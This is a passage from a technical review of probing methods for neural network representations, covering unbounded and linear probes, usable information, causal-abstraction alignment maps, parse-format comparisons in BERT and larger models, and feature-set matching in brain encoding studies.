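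The linear fit was also far from perfect. A linear probe on the decimal digits explains about 68% of the variance in the highest binary digit, which is 1 for numbers of 65,536 and above, but only about 3% of the variance in the lowest, which is 1 for odd numbers. An unbounded probe would explain 100% of the variance in all 17 binary digits from either the decimal digits or Roman numerals, because both determine the number.

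The simulation's designers proposed testing whether two systems are the same representation in different notations by checking whether their parts match one to one. If each decimal digit is replaced with its own letter, the parts still match and only the names have changed. Binary digits don't match decimal digits in this way, so binary and decimal count as different representations. An unbounded probe gives the same score in both cases, so its score doesn't distinguish a change of names from a change of organisation.

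### Decoding probes and the data-processing inequality

For decoding probes, the corresponding result comes from information theory. Let T be the feature a probe tries to decode, such as a word's class, and let R be the activation. A perfect decoding probe would extract all of their mutual information, written I(T; R). If *c* is any function applied to the activation, then R together with *c*(R) carries no more than R alone, so

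$$I(T;R) = I(T;c(R)) + I(T;R \mid c(R))$$

The last term is the information about T that R adds once *c*(R) is known. It can't be negative, so I(T; R) ≥ I(T; *c*(R)). This is the data-processing inequality, so computing *c*(R) from R can lose information about T but can't add any.

A feature set computed entirely from another cannot contain information that the other lacks, which is why a decoder can find faces in the activity of the retina. Each layer of a network computes its activations from the layer before, so a perfect decoding probe will never show that information about syntax increases with depth, however much processing the layers do.

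Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argued in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that BERT's activations contain exactly as much information about syntax as the text does, assuming that no two sentences produce the same activations. BERT computes its activations from the sentence S, so I(T; S) ≥ I(T; BERT(S)). Under the assumption, the sentence can in principle be computed from the activations, so the inequality also holds in the other direction and the two quantities are equal.

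A perfect probe would therefore score the same on BERT, on the raw text and on any other network that gives different sentences different representations, including an untrained one. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that "a perfect probe provides insights about language and not about the actual representations". For example, comparing a perfect probe on BERT with one on isolated words would measure how much the rest of a sentence helps in tagging a word, which is a property of the language, such as English or Turkish.

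They assumed that activations are unique because there are countably many sentences but uncountably many vectors, which makes a coincidence infinitely unlikely. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved uniqueness for the left-to-right transformers used in most current language models. For any two different prompts, the distance between their final activations is a smooth (real-analytic) function of the network's weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights that random initialisation has zero probability of hitting. It isn't zero everywhere, because one can construct weights that separate the two prompts. They also showed that the probability of being in that set remains zero after any finite number of gradient-descent steps.

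A search through billions of comparisons across six models found no collisions. The theorem has exceptions, such as networks with weights rounded to a few bits or two vocabulary items that share the same vector. It also doesn't cover BERT, which uses context from both directions, though by the counting argument, collisions there are still very unlikely.

Nikolaou and colleagues also built an algorithm that recovers the exact text from the activations of one layer. Starting at the first token, it runs the network on candidates from the vocabulary, keeps the one that reproduces the observed activation, and moves on to the next token. This works because the activations contain all the information about the text, but the algorithm needs a copy of the network to extract it. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) similarly states that every set of GPT-2 activations comes from exactly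 one text, and that the hard part is finding that text efficiently.

### What happens with trained probes

Pimentel and colleagues tested how far real probes are from perfect ones. They trained neural networks to predict word classes in eleven languages from three inputs: the activations of a multilingual BERT, vectors from the older fastText method, which gives each word the same vector in every context, and a plain index of words with a separate learned entry for each. They trained 50 probes for each input and kept the one that did best on validation data. The table shows the uncertainty about word class, in bits, that remains after probing each input.

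| Language | No input | BERT | fastText | Word index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | 3.04 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 1.15 |
| English | 3.61 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.64 |
| Turkish | 3.03 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.88 |

In principle, the word can be computed from BERT's activation, and the fastText vector from the word. BERT should therefore leave no more uncertainty than fastText about the property being probed. But it leaves more in Turkish, and it leaves less in only five of the eleven languages. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the violations of this expectation to limited training data, which made some of the functions too hard for the probes to learn.

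The last two columns compare fastText vectors with word indices. As long as no two words share a fastText vector, the vector and the index can each be computed from the other, so a perfect probe would do equally well with either. The trained probes did much better with the fastText vectors in every language, and in Turkish the index left almost four times as much uncertainty. Similar words have similar fastText vectors, so a probe can apply what it learned about common words to rare ones, much as the word-class probe could make a sensible guess about *sleep*.

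Comparisons with trained probes are informative, but they measure how easily a probe can extract information. Pimentel and colleagues urged researchers to define this "ease of extraction" properly, and usable information, which a later section covers, is one attempt to do so. Nikoulina, Tezekbayev and colleagues (2021), in *The Rediscovery Hypothesis*, defended ordinary probes on similar grounds. They removed growing shares of the weights of language models and tracked how well probes could decode linguistic labels. Since the representations all had the same number of dimensions and the probes the same capacity, they argued, any difference in score must come from the representations. That seems right, but if each pruned model still gives different sentences different representations, the difference must be in how the representations arrange information, not in how much they contain.

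If a network represents different inputs differently, a perfect decoding probe predicts without error any feature set that a program can compute from the text. Two such sets therefore tie even when neither can be computed from the other. For example, word class and "begins with a vowel" would both score 100%. A perfect encoding probe necessarily gives two sets the same score only if they group the inputs in the same way, which is another reason to use encoding probes to compare feature sets.

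### Aligning any network with any algorithm

Probes find correlations, so many researchers now test interpretations by changing activations and watching what the network does. One such approach, causal abstraction, starts from a hypothesis about the algorithm a network uses. For example, if a model must complete "Anna and Tom went to the shop. Tom gave a book to", the hypothesis might be that the network stores one yes-or-no variable, whether the giver was named first, and answers with the other person.

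To test this, a researcher needs an alignment map, a reversible function that turns a layer's activations into new coordinates, some of which are supposed to hold the variable. The researcher runs the network on the sentence about Anna and Tom and on a second sentence in which the first-named person is the giver. They copy the variable's coordinates from the second run into the first, convert the result back to activations and let the network finish. If the hypothesis is right, the network should now answer "Tom". Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps that produce the output the algorithm predicts.

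The alignment map plays the role of the probe, and most studies have restricted it to linear functions. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, a group that included Pimentel, asked what happens without the restriction. They proved that any algorithm for a task can then be aligned perfectly with any network, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
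- Different inputs have different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network is wide and deep enough to give each variable of the algorithm a place, with room to spare.
- The network solves the task.

The proof builds the map as a lookup table. Because the inputs are countable and the real numbers aren't, the map can give each activation a unique value in every coordinate, so any one coordinate identifies the whole input. A swap then produces a combination of coordinates that no ordinary input produces. Since the map can send this combination to any unused activation, the proof uses one that makes the network give the output the algorithm specifies. The construction doesn't use the structure of the network's computation.

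Their experiments show that trained maps come close to this in practice. In one task, small networks were given two pairs of vectors and had to judge whether the vectors matched within both pairs or within neither. With linear maps, two candidate algorithms fitted the early layers well and the third layer much worse, which could be read as showing where the network stores its intermediate results. With flexible non-linear maps, both algorithms fitted every layer almost perfectly. The most flexible maps also reached over 80% on networks with random weights.

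For the task with names, Sutter and colleagues used Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters, of which only the two largest had learned the task. Non-linear maps aligned the algorithm almost perfectly with models of every size, even when the weights were random and the model couldn't do the task. The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, so it doesn't cover these cases. By contrast, the accuracy of linear maps for the largest model rose during training roughly in step with the model's own performance.

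In their most direct test of choosing between descriptions, they trained a network to solve a logic problem with a particular algorithm, then aligned it with that algorithm and with a rival that gives the same outputs through different intermediate variables. With linear maps, accuracy at the layer where the right algorithm had been built in was near-perfect for that algorithm and about 75% for the rival. When they trained a network on the rival instead, linear maps again gave higher accuracy for the right algorithm, with about 65% for the wrong one. With non-linear maps, both algorithms scored nearly perfectly in both networks. Neither algorithm's intermediate variables can be computed from the other's, so this tie arises for the same reason as the one in decoding, because the activations determine the input and the input determines both sets of variables.

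Two of their results show limits to the problem. A third algorithm for the vector task, which required the network to store the whole first vector, never scored far above chance (50%) with any map. They traced this to the maps' limited capacity, since the same kind of map could fit 1,000 training examples almost perfectly but not 1.28 million. When they tested the name task on names absent from training, no map worked for the randomly initialised model, while the non-linear maps still worked perfectly for the trained one. The near-perfect scores on random networks seem to depend on memorising particular names, and testing on new names again distinguished a model that can do the task from one that can't.

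Sutter and colleagues describe the theorem as a form of extreme overfitting. It proves that a map exists but doesn't guarantee that one can learn it from limited data. They also say that two of its assumptions can fail, because different inputs may share activations in some networks, and some language models have output layers too narrow to produce every token. However, their trained maps did work on new sentences with familiar names, and they don't know why.

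They found no principled way to decide how flexible a map should be, and recommended linear maps to researchers who have reason to think the network encodes the relevant variables linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) gives some support for that assumption, reporting that nobody had yet found a pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable non-linearly, although some variables take up several dimensions.

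Requiring maps to be linear does not entirely prevent spurious pathways. *Parasite Features* (2026) gives conditions under which linear maps find them by linking features that have no causal connection in the network but together imitate the variable the researcher is looking for. In one of its tasks, a linear map more flexible than a rotation made the gender of a sentence's subject appear to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Rotations are less prone to this, but they failed on tasks that needed a more flexible map.

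## What a restricted probe compares

If each of two feature sets can be computed from the other, an unbounded probe gives both the same score. A linear probe often gives them different scores because it can't learn most such conversions, but the size of the difference depends on how the researcher encodes the features as numbers.

### Four words, several codings

The unit from the previous section has activations of 1, 3, 6 and 10 for *cat*, *dog*, *run* and *eat*. Suppose each word is now described by a single numeric code, 1, 2, 3 and 4 in that order. The best linear probe predicts 3 times the code minus 2.5, which gives 0.5, 3.5, 6.5 and 9.5. Each prediction is off by 0.5, so the total squared error is 1, compared with 46 for always predicting the average, and R² is about 0.98.

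Now suppose the codes are 3, 1, 4 and 2. The best line is flat and predicts 5 for every word, so R² is 0. Both codings identify every word, so they carry the same information.

The table adds two feature sets and two more flexible probes. A quadratic probe can also use the square of each feature, and a cubic probe the square and the cube.

| Feature set | Linear | Quadratic | Cubic |
|---|---|---|---|
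| Codes 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Codes 3, 1, 4, 2 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| Word class (0 or 1) | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| One column per word | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Word class is coarser than the codes, so it can never score higher than they do with an unbounded probe. With a linear probe, however, it scores 78 points higher than the codes 3, 1, 4, 2, and with a cubic probe it scores 22 points lower.

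In the last row, each word has its own column, which contains 1 for that word and 0 for the others. The linear probe then has a separate weight for every word and works as a lookup table, and an unbounded probe could do no more here. Researchers usually code categories this way, so readers can tell little about how restricted a probe is from the word "linear" alone.

The codes 1, 2, 3, 4 do well only because they happen to follow the order of the activations. The average R² over all 24 ways to assign these codes to the four words is 1/3, the chance value *p*/(*n* − 1) for one irrelevant feature and four inputs. Someone who chose the codes after looking at the activations could always get a perfect score, for example with 1, 3, 6 and 10. For a fair comparison, researchers have to fix the coding in advance.

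Under least squares, multiplying the codes by a nonzero constant, adding a constant or replacing several columns with invertible weighted sums of them does not change a linear probe's score. These are called affine recodings. Other invertible recodings can change a linear probe's score, although they would not affect an unbounded probe. A linear probe's score therefore depends on the features, their coding and the probe class.

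### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, put this dependence on the probe into a general definition. Usable information measures how much one variable helps predict another when the predictor must come from a stated class of functions, written 𝒱. For a feature set A and activations X, it is

$$I_{\mathcal V}(A\to X) = H_{\mathcal V}(X\mid\varnothing) - H_{\mathcal V}(X\mid A), \qquad H_{\mathcal V}(X\mid A) = \inf_{f\in\mathcal V} E\big[-\log f[A](X)\big]$$

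Each function *f* in 𝒱 takes the values of the features and returns a probability distribution over activations. The penalty −log *f*[A](X) is large when *f* gave a low probability to the activation that occurred. H(X | A) is the lowest average penalty that the class 𝒱 allows (the "inf" in the formula), and H(X | ∅) is the lowest without any features. Usable information is H(X | ∅) − H(X | A). It can't be negative, because the definition requires 𝒱 to include predictors that ignore their input.

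If 𝒱 contains all functions, usable information is ordinary mutual information. Now let 𝒱 contain linear probes that return a Gaussian distribution around their prediction, with a fixed variance of ½. The penalty is then the squared error plus a constant, and the constant cancels in the subtraction, which leaves

$$I_{\mathcal V}(A\to X) = R^2\cdot \mathrm{Var}(X)$$

So the R² of a linear probe is the usable information as a share of the total variance. The four activations above have a variance of 46/4 = 11.5. Their usable information is 11.25 if the codes are 1, 2, 3, 4, but it is 0 if the codes are 3, 1, 4, 2.

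Sorting the second set of codes into the first creates usable information by computation alone. Xu and colleagues illustrate this with an encrypted message. With unlimited computing power, one can recover the plain text from the encrypted version, so both have the same mutual information with, say, the topic of the message. But a program that classifies ordinary text can barely predict the topic before decryption and can predict it easily afterward. The data-processing inequality therefore fails for usable information. Xu and colleagues count this as an advantage, since networks are trained to compute features that make prediction easier.

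The proof that a coarser set never wins relied on a probe that first applies the rule from A to B and then predicts from B. The inequality still holds whenever the rule followed by any probe from 𝒱 is itself in 𝒱. For linear probes, this covers every linear rule, and many rules between sets of labels are linear. For example, if "singular noun" and "plural noun" each have a column, their sum is the column for "noun". With enough data, a linear probe on the fine word classes therefore always does at least as well as one on the coarse classes. Restricting the probe to linear functions can let syntactic labels beat letters, because no linear function of the letters can parse a sentence, but it can't let coarse labels beat finer ones from the same set.

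Usable information also depends on the direction of prediction. Mutual information between features and activations is symmetric, but a linear probe may predict features from activations much better than activations from features. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes a related case, in which a representation that encodes a property highly non-linearly has high total information about it but little usable information.

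In *Conditional probing* (2021), Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues brought the definition into the study of language models. They treat the choice of 𝒱 as a hypothesis about how a network encodes structure, and advise researchers to choose it for reasons outside the theory. The theory only makes the choice explicit and can't determine which class is right.

### When the limit is the amount of data

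Usable information refers to the best function in the class, no matter how many examples it would take to find it. Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, limit the data instead. They call the restriction to linear probes arbitrary and ask how much a learner can extract from a representation R about a label T after seeing *N* examples, written **d**. The learner starts with a prior over the parameters of its model and updates it on the examples. The Bayesian mutual information is

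$$I_\theta(R\to T\mid \mathbf d) = H_\theta(T\mid \mathbf d) - H_\theta(T\mid R,\mathbf d), \qquad H_\theta(T\mid \mathbf d) = -\sum_t p(t)\log p_\theta(t\mid \mathbf d)$$

Here *p* is the true distribution of labels and *p*θ is the learner's prediction. The expected loss weights the learner's errors by how often each label occurs under *p*, so it is higher when *p*θ differs from *p*.

The result can be negative. Suppose someone flips two fair, unrelated coins, and the learner's prior gives them a two-thirds chance of matching. The learner's average penalty for predicting the second coin is 1 bit before it sees the first, and ½ log₂(3/2) + ½ log₂ 3, or about 1.085 bits, afterward. The first coin therefore provides about −0.085 bits of information about the second. The mutual information is 0, and the learner would gradually correct its belief as it saw more examples.

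As *N* grows, the measure converges to the true mutual information if the learner's model can express the true distribution, and otherwise to usable information for the functions that the model can express. The data-processing inequality fails for this measure too.

Pimentel and Cotterell plotted the measure against *N* for word classes and for the labels of parse relations in English, Basque, Marathi and Turkish. For each task they ran 50 experiments using linear probes and small neural networks, with sample sizes from one example to the whole treebank (a collection of parsed sentences). In English, random vectors, one for each word, started far behind fastText vectors and slowly approached them as data grew, as expected if the two have the same total information. With very little data, BERT and two similar models had negative information about English parse relations, so a learner would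 have done better to ignore them. The information from fastText vectors, which have fewer dimensions, stayed positive.

These were decoding probes, but encoding probes behave similarly. In the earlier example, the larger feature set overtook the smaller one at 2,041 tokens. Measuring along the whole curve avoids picking one class of functions by hand, but the curve still depends on the prior and the model. The result is also harder to report, because two curves may cross, and a researcher must then say which amount of data matters.

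### Why linear, and whether the line is arbitrary

In *Beyond linear regression*, Ivanova and colleagues defend linear probes for comparing feature sets, using the earlier example of an image network's early and late layers. They are more sceptical of a second argument, from neuroscience, that a linear probe imitates the way one brain area reads another. They point out that this argument applies only to decoding, and that linear regression is "a fairly arbitrary threshold" for what a neuron could read out. It excludes non-linear readouts that real neurons may perform, and it allows signals that neurons don't use. For example, a linear decoder can recover the orientation of a pattern from coarse biases across voxels in the visual cortex.

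A linear probe can also favour the wrong feature set when the measurement is non-linear. In fMRI, the blood response is a distorted version of the neural response, so a feature set that shares the distortion may score higher than one that is closer to the neural response. Probes of artificial networks avoid this problem because researchers can read the activations exactly.

Ivanova and colleagues propose measuring a probe's complexity instead of classifying it as linear or non-linear. The measure could be its number of weights, its description length or the number of examples it needs. If two feature sets predict equally well, the one that needs the simpler probe may be the better description.

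Researchers make probes linear either to limit what the probe can learn by itself or because they assume the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks encode features as directions in activation space. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) makes this distinction when it explains why it leaves out a well-known 2019 probe for parse trees, which was made linear only so that it couldn't learn to parse by itself. A researcher who reads a low linear score as evidence that the network lacks a feature needs the hypothesis to be true, but one who only wants a weak probe doesn't.

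Restricting a decoding probe to be linear may weaken it less than researchers expect. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, show that a linear probe can read almost any smooth property from enough random features. In their simulation, they passed a pair of numbers through a fixed random transformation and then through a small network with random weights. Once the network was about 100 units wide, a linear probe recovered both numbers almost perfectly, as well as it did from a network trained to represent them.

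A linear encoding probe separated the two networks. At a width of 1,024, the pair of numbers explained 99% of the variance in a network trained with a penalty on large weights, 78% in one trained without the penalty, and about 20% in the random network. The researchers also tested six pretrained vision networks and placed them between the random case and the ideal linear one.

They also prove that a linear encoding probe on *r* features can't explain more variance than the *r* directions along which the activations vary most, because its predictions lie in a flat space of *r* dimensions and no such space captures more variance than those directions do. In the random network, the two leading directions held about 25% of the variance, so a score of 20% was about four fifths of what any two features could reach. A feature with only two classes can explain at most the leading direction's share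 of the variance, however clearly the network encodes it. An unbounded probe has no such ceiling, because a single number can trace a curve through the whole space. A low linear score doesn't show that a feature is missing, since the network may encode it along a curve.

Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, partly answer the charge of arbitrariness. They prove, under mild conditions, that if two language models give the same output scores for every input, an invertible affine map connects their final-layer activations. A layer's coordinates are therefore partly accidental, and a class of probes shouldn't give different answers when only the coordinates change. They also require that a probe have a limited number of adjustable weights, and show that only classes of polynomials up to some fixed degree meet both requirements. After constants, the simplest of these classes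 is linear probes, followed by quadratic probes.

This rules out many classes of probe but leaves the degree open. The same mathematics applies to an encoding probe, with the feature columns in place of the activations. In the four-word table, changing the degree from 2 to 3 reverses the ranking. The degree can matter in practice too. On a task that required comparing two tokens, a simple quadratic probe beat a linear one by 17 to 20 points across Pythia models of different sizes, on a scale where guessing scores 50 and a perfect probe scores 100. The theorem about coordinates also covers only the final layer.

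Linear functions may be too flexible for some purposes. In causal abstraction, *Parasite Features* reported spurious pathways that needed only a rotation and a free linear map on two coordinates.

### One parse in two formats

Kulmizev and colleagues give the best-documented case of a restricted probe separating two descriptions with nearly the same content. They compared two formats for parse trees, Universal Dependencies (UD) and its surface-syntactic variant (SUD), which agree on most relations and differ mainly in how they treat function words such as prepositions and auxiliary verbs. SUD's designers call it "near-isomorphic" to UD, and the study used SUD trees converted from UD treebanks.

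In "The dog has chased the cat from the room", UD makes *chased* the root and links it directly to *room*, with *has* depending on *chased* and *from* on *room*. SUD makes *has* the root, and a chain runs from *has* to *chased* to *from* to *room* to *the*. The longest path from the root is 2 steps in the UD tree and 4 in the SUD tree. Across the 13 languages in the study, the average height was 4.2 for UD and 5.9 for SUD.

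The study used the 2019 probe mentioned above, known as a structural probe. It learns a matrix B such that the squared distance between two words' activations, after multiplication by B, matches the number of steps between the words in the tree:

$$d_B(h_i,h_j) = \lVert B(h_i-h_j)\rVert^2$$

A second matrix does the same for each word's depth below the root. Kulmizev and colleagues combined the two outputs into a tree, treating the shallower word of each linked pair as the head, and counted how many words the probe attached to the correct head. Every word has exactly one head in both formats (the root counts as attached to a dummy word), so the two scores are on the same scale, which is rare for decoding probes.

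UD led from layer 3 of BERT onward, by 3 percentage points at layer 7 and by 4 points for a weighted average of all layers. ELMo also did better with UD. The lead varied a lot by language. It was 10 points or more in Italian and Japanese, while results for Basque leaned towards SUD and neither was clearly ahead in Finnish, Korean and Turkish. Cutting every treebank to 3,664 sentences, the size of the smallest, hardly changed the gap.

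Tree height accounted for much of this variation. In Japanese, SUD trees are almost twice as tall as UD trees (8.2 against 4.4), whereas in Turkish they are only about a tenth taller. Across languages, the extra height of SUD trees correlated with UD's lead at 0.82. The two formats scored equally on sentences of up to ten words, and SUD fell behind as sentences grew longer. The errors were concentrated on function words. A UD probe can attach *from* to the nearby noun *room*, but a SUD probe has to attach it to the word that the whole phrase modifies. In UD, the noun is attached to that word instead, yet accuracy on nouns was no lower with UD.

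Kulmizev and colleagues then trained full parsers, adjusting BERT's weights as well. The parsers attached 89.9% of words correctly in UD and 89.6% in SUD. When they also had to name the relation, they scored 86.5% in UD and 86.8% in SUD. Neither difference was statistically significant. Kulmizev and colleagues conclude that SUD trees are not harder to learn in general, and that BERT's activations fit UD better.

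Fine-tuning changes the activations, so the parsers' scores reflect what BERT could learn to produce, not what its activations already held. But they do show that the gap of 3 or 4 points is specific to one kind of probe on one set of activations. A linear probe that measures distances recovered the shorter trees more accurately, and it seems safer to conclude only that this reflects how BERT arranges syntactic information. The result is weak evidence that BERT represents the UD analysis of a sentence in preference to the SUD one, since the two contain almost the same information.

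The same difference in complexity can also favour opposite feature sets, depending on what the probe predicts. In encoding, the probe predicts activations from the features, so a more complex set gives it more to work with and tends to score higher. When the probe predicts the features instead, added complexity makes the task harder, and the more complex set tends to score lower.

Height may not be the whole explanation. *A Systematic Comparison of Syntactic Representations of Dependency Parsing* (2025) trained parsers on UD and on transformed versions of it. The parsers mostly scored better on UD, and measures of complexity and learnability could not fully explain why.

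### Other probes and newer models

A method without a trained probe reversed the ranking. In *Syntactic Substitutability as Unsupervised Dependency Syntax*, Jian and Reddy (2022) built trees from BERT's attention weights, which determine how much each word draws on every other. They averaged the weights over versions of a sentence in which BERT had replaced one word with another of the same kind, then linked the words with the strongest connections. On 1,000 English sentences, the trees matched 59.0% of the links in SUD and 46.4% of those in UD. SUD also scored higher without the replacements, at 56.0% to UD's 44.3%.

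Much of the gap came from links that skip over function words. The method found only 2.3% of UD's links of the type that joins *chased* to *room*, but 79.3% of the links in the broader SUD relation that includes the corresponding link to the preposition. Jian and Reddy suggest that attention weights and a trained probe may recover different kinds of linguistic information. The two studies also used different versions of BERT, and only one covered languages other than English, so the probe may not explain the whole reversal.

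Other annotation formats raise the same problem. *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* (2022) describes how probing results for labels of who did what to whom in a sentence changed depending on which of four annotation schemes was used.

UD and SUD are unusually close. Kulmizev and Nivre (2021), in *Schrödinger's Tree*, point out that converting trees from one syntactic theory to another usually relies on rough rules and loses information. They call such formats "not commensurable, strictly speaking", meaning that no exact translation exists between them. Their probe scores can still be compared without an exact translation.

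More recent work on larger models tests whether a probe trained on one format detects only what that format contains. Chen and Chin (2026), in *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, trained linear structural probes on UD distances in 13 language models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. They then applied the probes to 1,000 sets of three questions, such as:

- "What did she see him eat?"
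- "What did she expect him to eat?"
- "What did she think he ate?"

In all three questions, UD puts the second subject (*him* or *he*) one step from its verb. If the probe reflected only UD distance, the three measurements would be equal. In all 13 models, at most layers, the measured distance was longer in the "expect" question than in the "see" question, and shorter in the "think" question. The differences were about 5% to 20% of the distance in the "see" question.

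Chen and Chin explain the pattern with a rival theory of syntax, in which the subject and verb of a full clause like "he ate" belong to a common unit that UD doesn't mark. To check for simpler explanations, they left the words of the question unchanged and replaced the activation of the main verb (*see*, *expect* or *think*) with one from another question. In 8 of the 13 models, the distance between *what* and the second subject and the distance between that subject and its verb then changed in opposite directions, as the theory predicts.

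A linear probe can thus score well on UD even when its distances also reflect distinctions that UD lacks, so a good score for one format doesn't show that the network uses that format. A good score may also reveal little about the network's behaviour. Chen and Chin cite a 2025 comparison of 32 models by Agarwal and colleagues, in which structural probes' accuracy did not predict how reliably a model preferred a grammatical sentence to a nearly identical ungrammatical one.

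## Matching feature sets by size and by random controls

A richer feature set keeps much of its advantage even when the probe is restricted, so researchers also try to match the sets in size or measure how much size alone improves probe performance.

The earlier example of words and word classes shows how much such a correction can matter. Houghton and colleagues found that word identity accounted for 19% to 38% of the variation in activations, and the noun–verb distinction for 1% to 3%. Suppose we sort their 78 word forms at random into two equal groups, to match the number of word classes. The averages for the 78 word forms can vary along 77 independent directions, and a random split captures one of them. If all the words are equally frequent, the split therefore explains on average 1/77 of the variance between words, or 0.25% to 0.5% of the total variance. Word class explains more than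 that in every model.

The ranking is now reversed, but this comparison isn't neutral either. Someone who chose the two groups by looking at the activations could find a split that explains much more than 0.5%. The ranking can therefore depend on how the sets are matched.

### Cutting both sets to the same number of dimensions

The usual tool is principal component analysis (PCA). It finds the direction along which the features vary most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they vary most, and so on. A matched comparison has four steps:

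1. Decide whether to scale all features to the same variance.
2. Find the components of each set, using only the fitting data.
3. Keep the first *k* components of both sets.
4. Fit the same kind of probe to both and score it on held-out data.

Random projection replaces the components with *k* random weighted sums of the features. With either method, both probes have the same number of weights, so under least squares, noise in the estimated weights raises their expected prediction error by the same proportion.

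The two sets may still carry different amounts of information. In the four-word example, the codes 3, 1, 4, 2 and the word classes each take up one column, but a cubic probe scores 1.00 with the codes and 0.78 with the classes.

Cutting a feature set with PCA can also remove the features that predict the activations, because PCA doesn't use the activations. Suppose a set has two uncorrelated features with variances of 9 and 1, and a unit's activation equals the second feature. The table shows the average R² of a linear probe after the set is cut to one column.

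| Features given to the probe | Average R² |
|---|---|
| Both features | 1.00 |
| First principal component | 0.00 |
| One random projection | 0.25 |
| One random projection, features first scaled to equal variance | 0.50 |

Matching can also overcorrect. In the earlier example of 10 features against 300, the best achievable R² was 0.30 for the small set and 0.40 for the large one. Suppose again that the 300 features are uncorrelated, have equal variance and share the predictive information evenly. Any 10 directions then hold a thirtieth of that information, so the large set's score falls from 0.40 to 0.013. Real feature sets usually have most of their variance in a few directions and lose less, but the loss differs from set to set.

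Researchers could match feature sets on measures of size other than the number of columns. Cheng and colleagues tried two linear measures of dimension on the layers of Pythia-6.9b, one of their language models, using fMRI data from one person. The number of components needed to cover 99% of the variance correlated with the layers' prediction scores at 0.86, while effective dimensionality correlated with them at −0.05. Two researchers who both say they control for dimension could therefore be controlling for quite different things.

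Comparing feature sets at a single value of *k* can also mislead, because a set whose useful components come late in the order looks weak at a small *k* and strong at a larger one. Using held-out data to find the components is a smaller risk. Huang and colleagues computed their components on both cartoon clips together, including the stretches used for scoring. This probably made little difference, since PCA doesn't use the brain data, but it is easy to avoid.

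PCA can also be used to test a specific objection. In *Predicted Cortex Is Not a Domain-General Prior*, Rodrigues (2026) predicted how memorable short videos are from two feature sets. The first was 1,024 numbers per clip from a visual network. The second was the predicted response of 20,484 points on the cortex, which a brain-prediction model computes partly from that network's output. With training on one collection of clips and testing on another, the rank correlation was 0.377 for the predicted brain responses and 0.301 for the visual features.

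The brain-prediction step might have helped only by compressing the visual features, so Rodrigues compressed them directly with PCA. The best PCA version reached 0.310. Retuning the ridge penalty raised the visual features to 0.325, but the brain-prediction version still led by 0.053 (95% confidence interval 0.003 to 0.102). Compression alone doesn't seem to explain the lead, though the interval barely excludes zero. When Rodrigues swapped the training and test collections, the visual features scored higher by 0.311, or by 0.283 when the features were first reduced to 100 components. Feature-set size had little effect on either result, but the choice of clips reversed the ranking.

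A baseline of the same size is more informative if it also contains the same kind of feature. *Neural network-based encoding in free-viewing fMRI with gaze-aware models* (2026) tests whether features taken from the point where a viewer was looking predict that viewer's brain activity. One baseline has the same number of features, but they are the first 1,472 principal components of the whole picture's features. Another takes its features from the centre of each frame. It differs from the tested model only in where it samples the picture, so comparing the two isolates the effect of gaze more cleanly.

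### Selecting features down to a common size

Principal components are mixtures of features, so a researcher who uses them can no longer say that "taste" or "motion" predicts a unit. Feature selection avoids this by keeping a subset of the original features. The researcher fits a sparse regression, which sets many weights to exactly zero, and keeps the features with nonzero weights. They then refit the probe on these features and score it on held-out data.

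Unlike PCA, selection uses the activations, so it has to use the fitting data only. Suppose 606 features have nothing to do with a unit, and a researcher picks the 35 that correlate best with it on 1,000 tokens. Those 35 will have an R² of about 0.16 on the same tokens, compared with 0.035 for 35 irrelevant features chosen in advance, but they won't help predict the unit on new tokens. When the features do carry information, selecting from a larger pool gives an advantage that lasts on held-out data, and the final number of features doesn't reflect it.

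In *SCRIBE*, Kolling, Moussa and colleagues (2026) used feature selection to answer the objection that their method's larger feature set might explain any lead over its closest rival, QAEmb. SCRIBE describes each content word in a text by 65 properties, such as brightness, pain and pleasantness. Four language models rate each property from 0 to 6 for the word in its context, and a ridge probe uses the averaged ratings to predict the fMRI responses of seven people listening to autobiographical stories. QAEmb describes each word by a language model's answers to 35 yes/no questions, chosen automatically from a pool of 606, so SCRIBE has nearly twice as many features.

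Kolling and colleagues followed QAEmb's approach and applied sparse selection to their own 65 features, keeping 33. The table lists the average correlation between predicted and recorded responses, adjusted for noise in the recordings.

| Brain region | SCRIBE, 65 features | SCRIBE, 33 features | QAEmb, 35 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole brain | 0.184 | 0.186 | 0.178 |
| Lateral temporal cortex | 0.154 | 0.152 | 0.144 |
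| Inferior and middle frontal gyrus | 0.131 | 0.134 | 0.133 |
| Angular gyrus | 0.140 | 0.138 | 0.127 |

The whole-brain difference between 65 and 33 features was not significant (*p* = 0.58). Four of the seven participants scored higher with the smaller set and three scored lower. SCRIBE and QAEmb were comparable over the whole brain to begin with, but SCRIBE had a significant lead in the angular gyrus, a region associated with combining the meanings of words. That lead was 0.013 with 65 features and 0.011 with 33, so most of it doesn't come from the number of features.

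The two sets can have similar column counts and still differ in other ways. SCRIBE has an advantage because a whole-number rating from 0 to 6 can carry up to 2.8 bits, while a yes/no answer can carry only 1. However, QAEmb's features came from a pool more than nine times as large, which works in its favour. SCRIBE's score also held up after half its features were removed, which suggests that many of the 65 were redundant and that the difference in size between the original sets was smaller than the counts implied.

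### Random features of the same size

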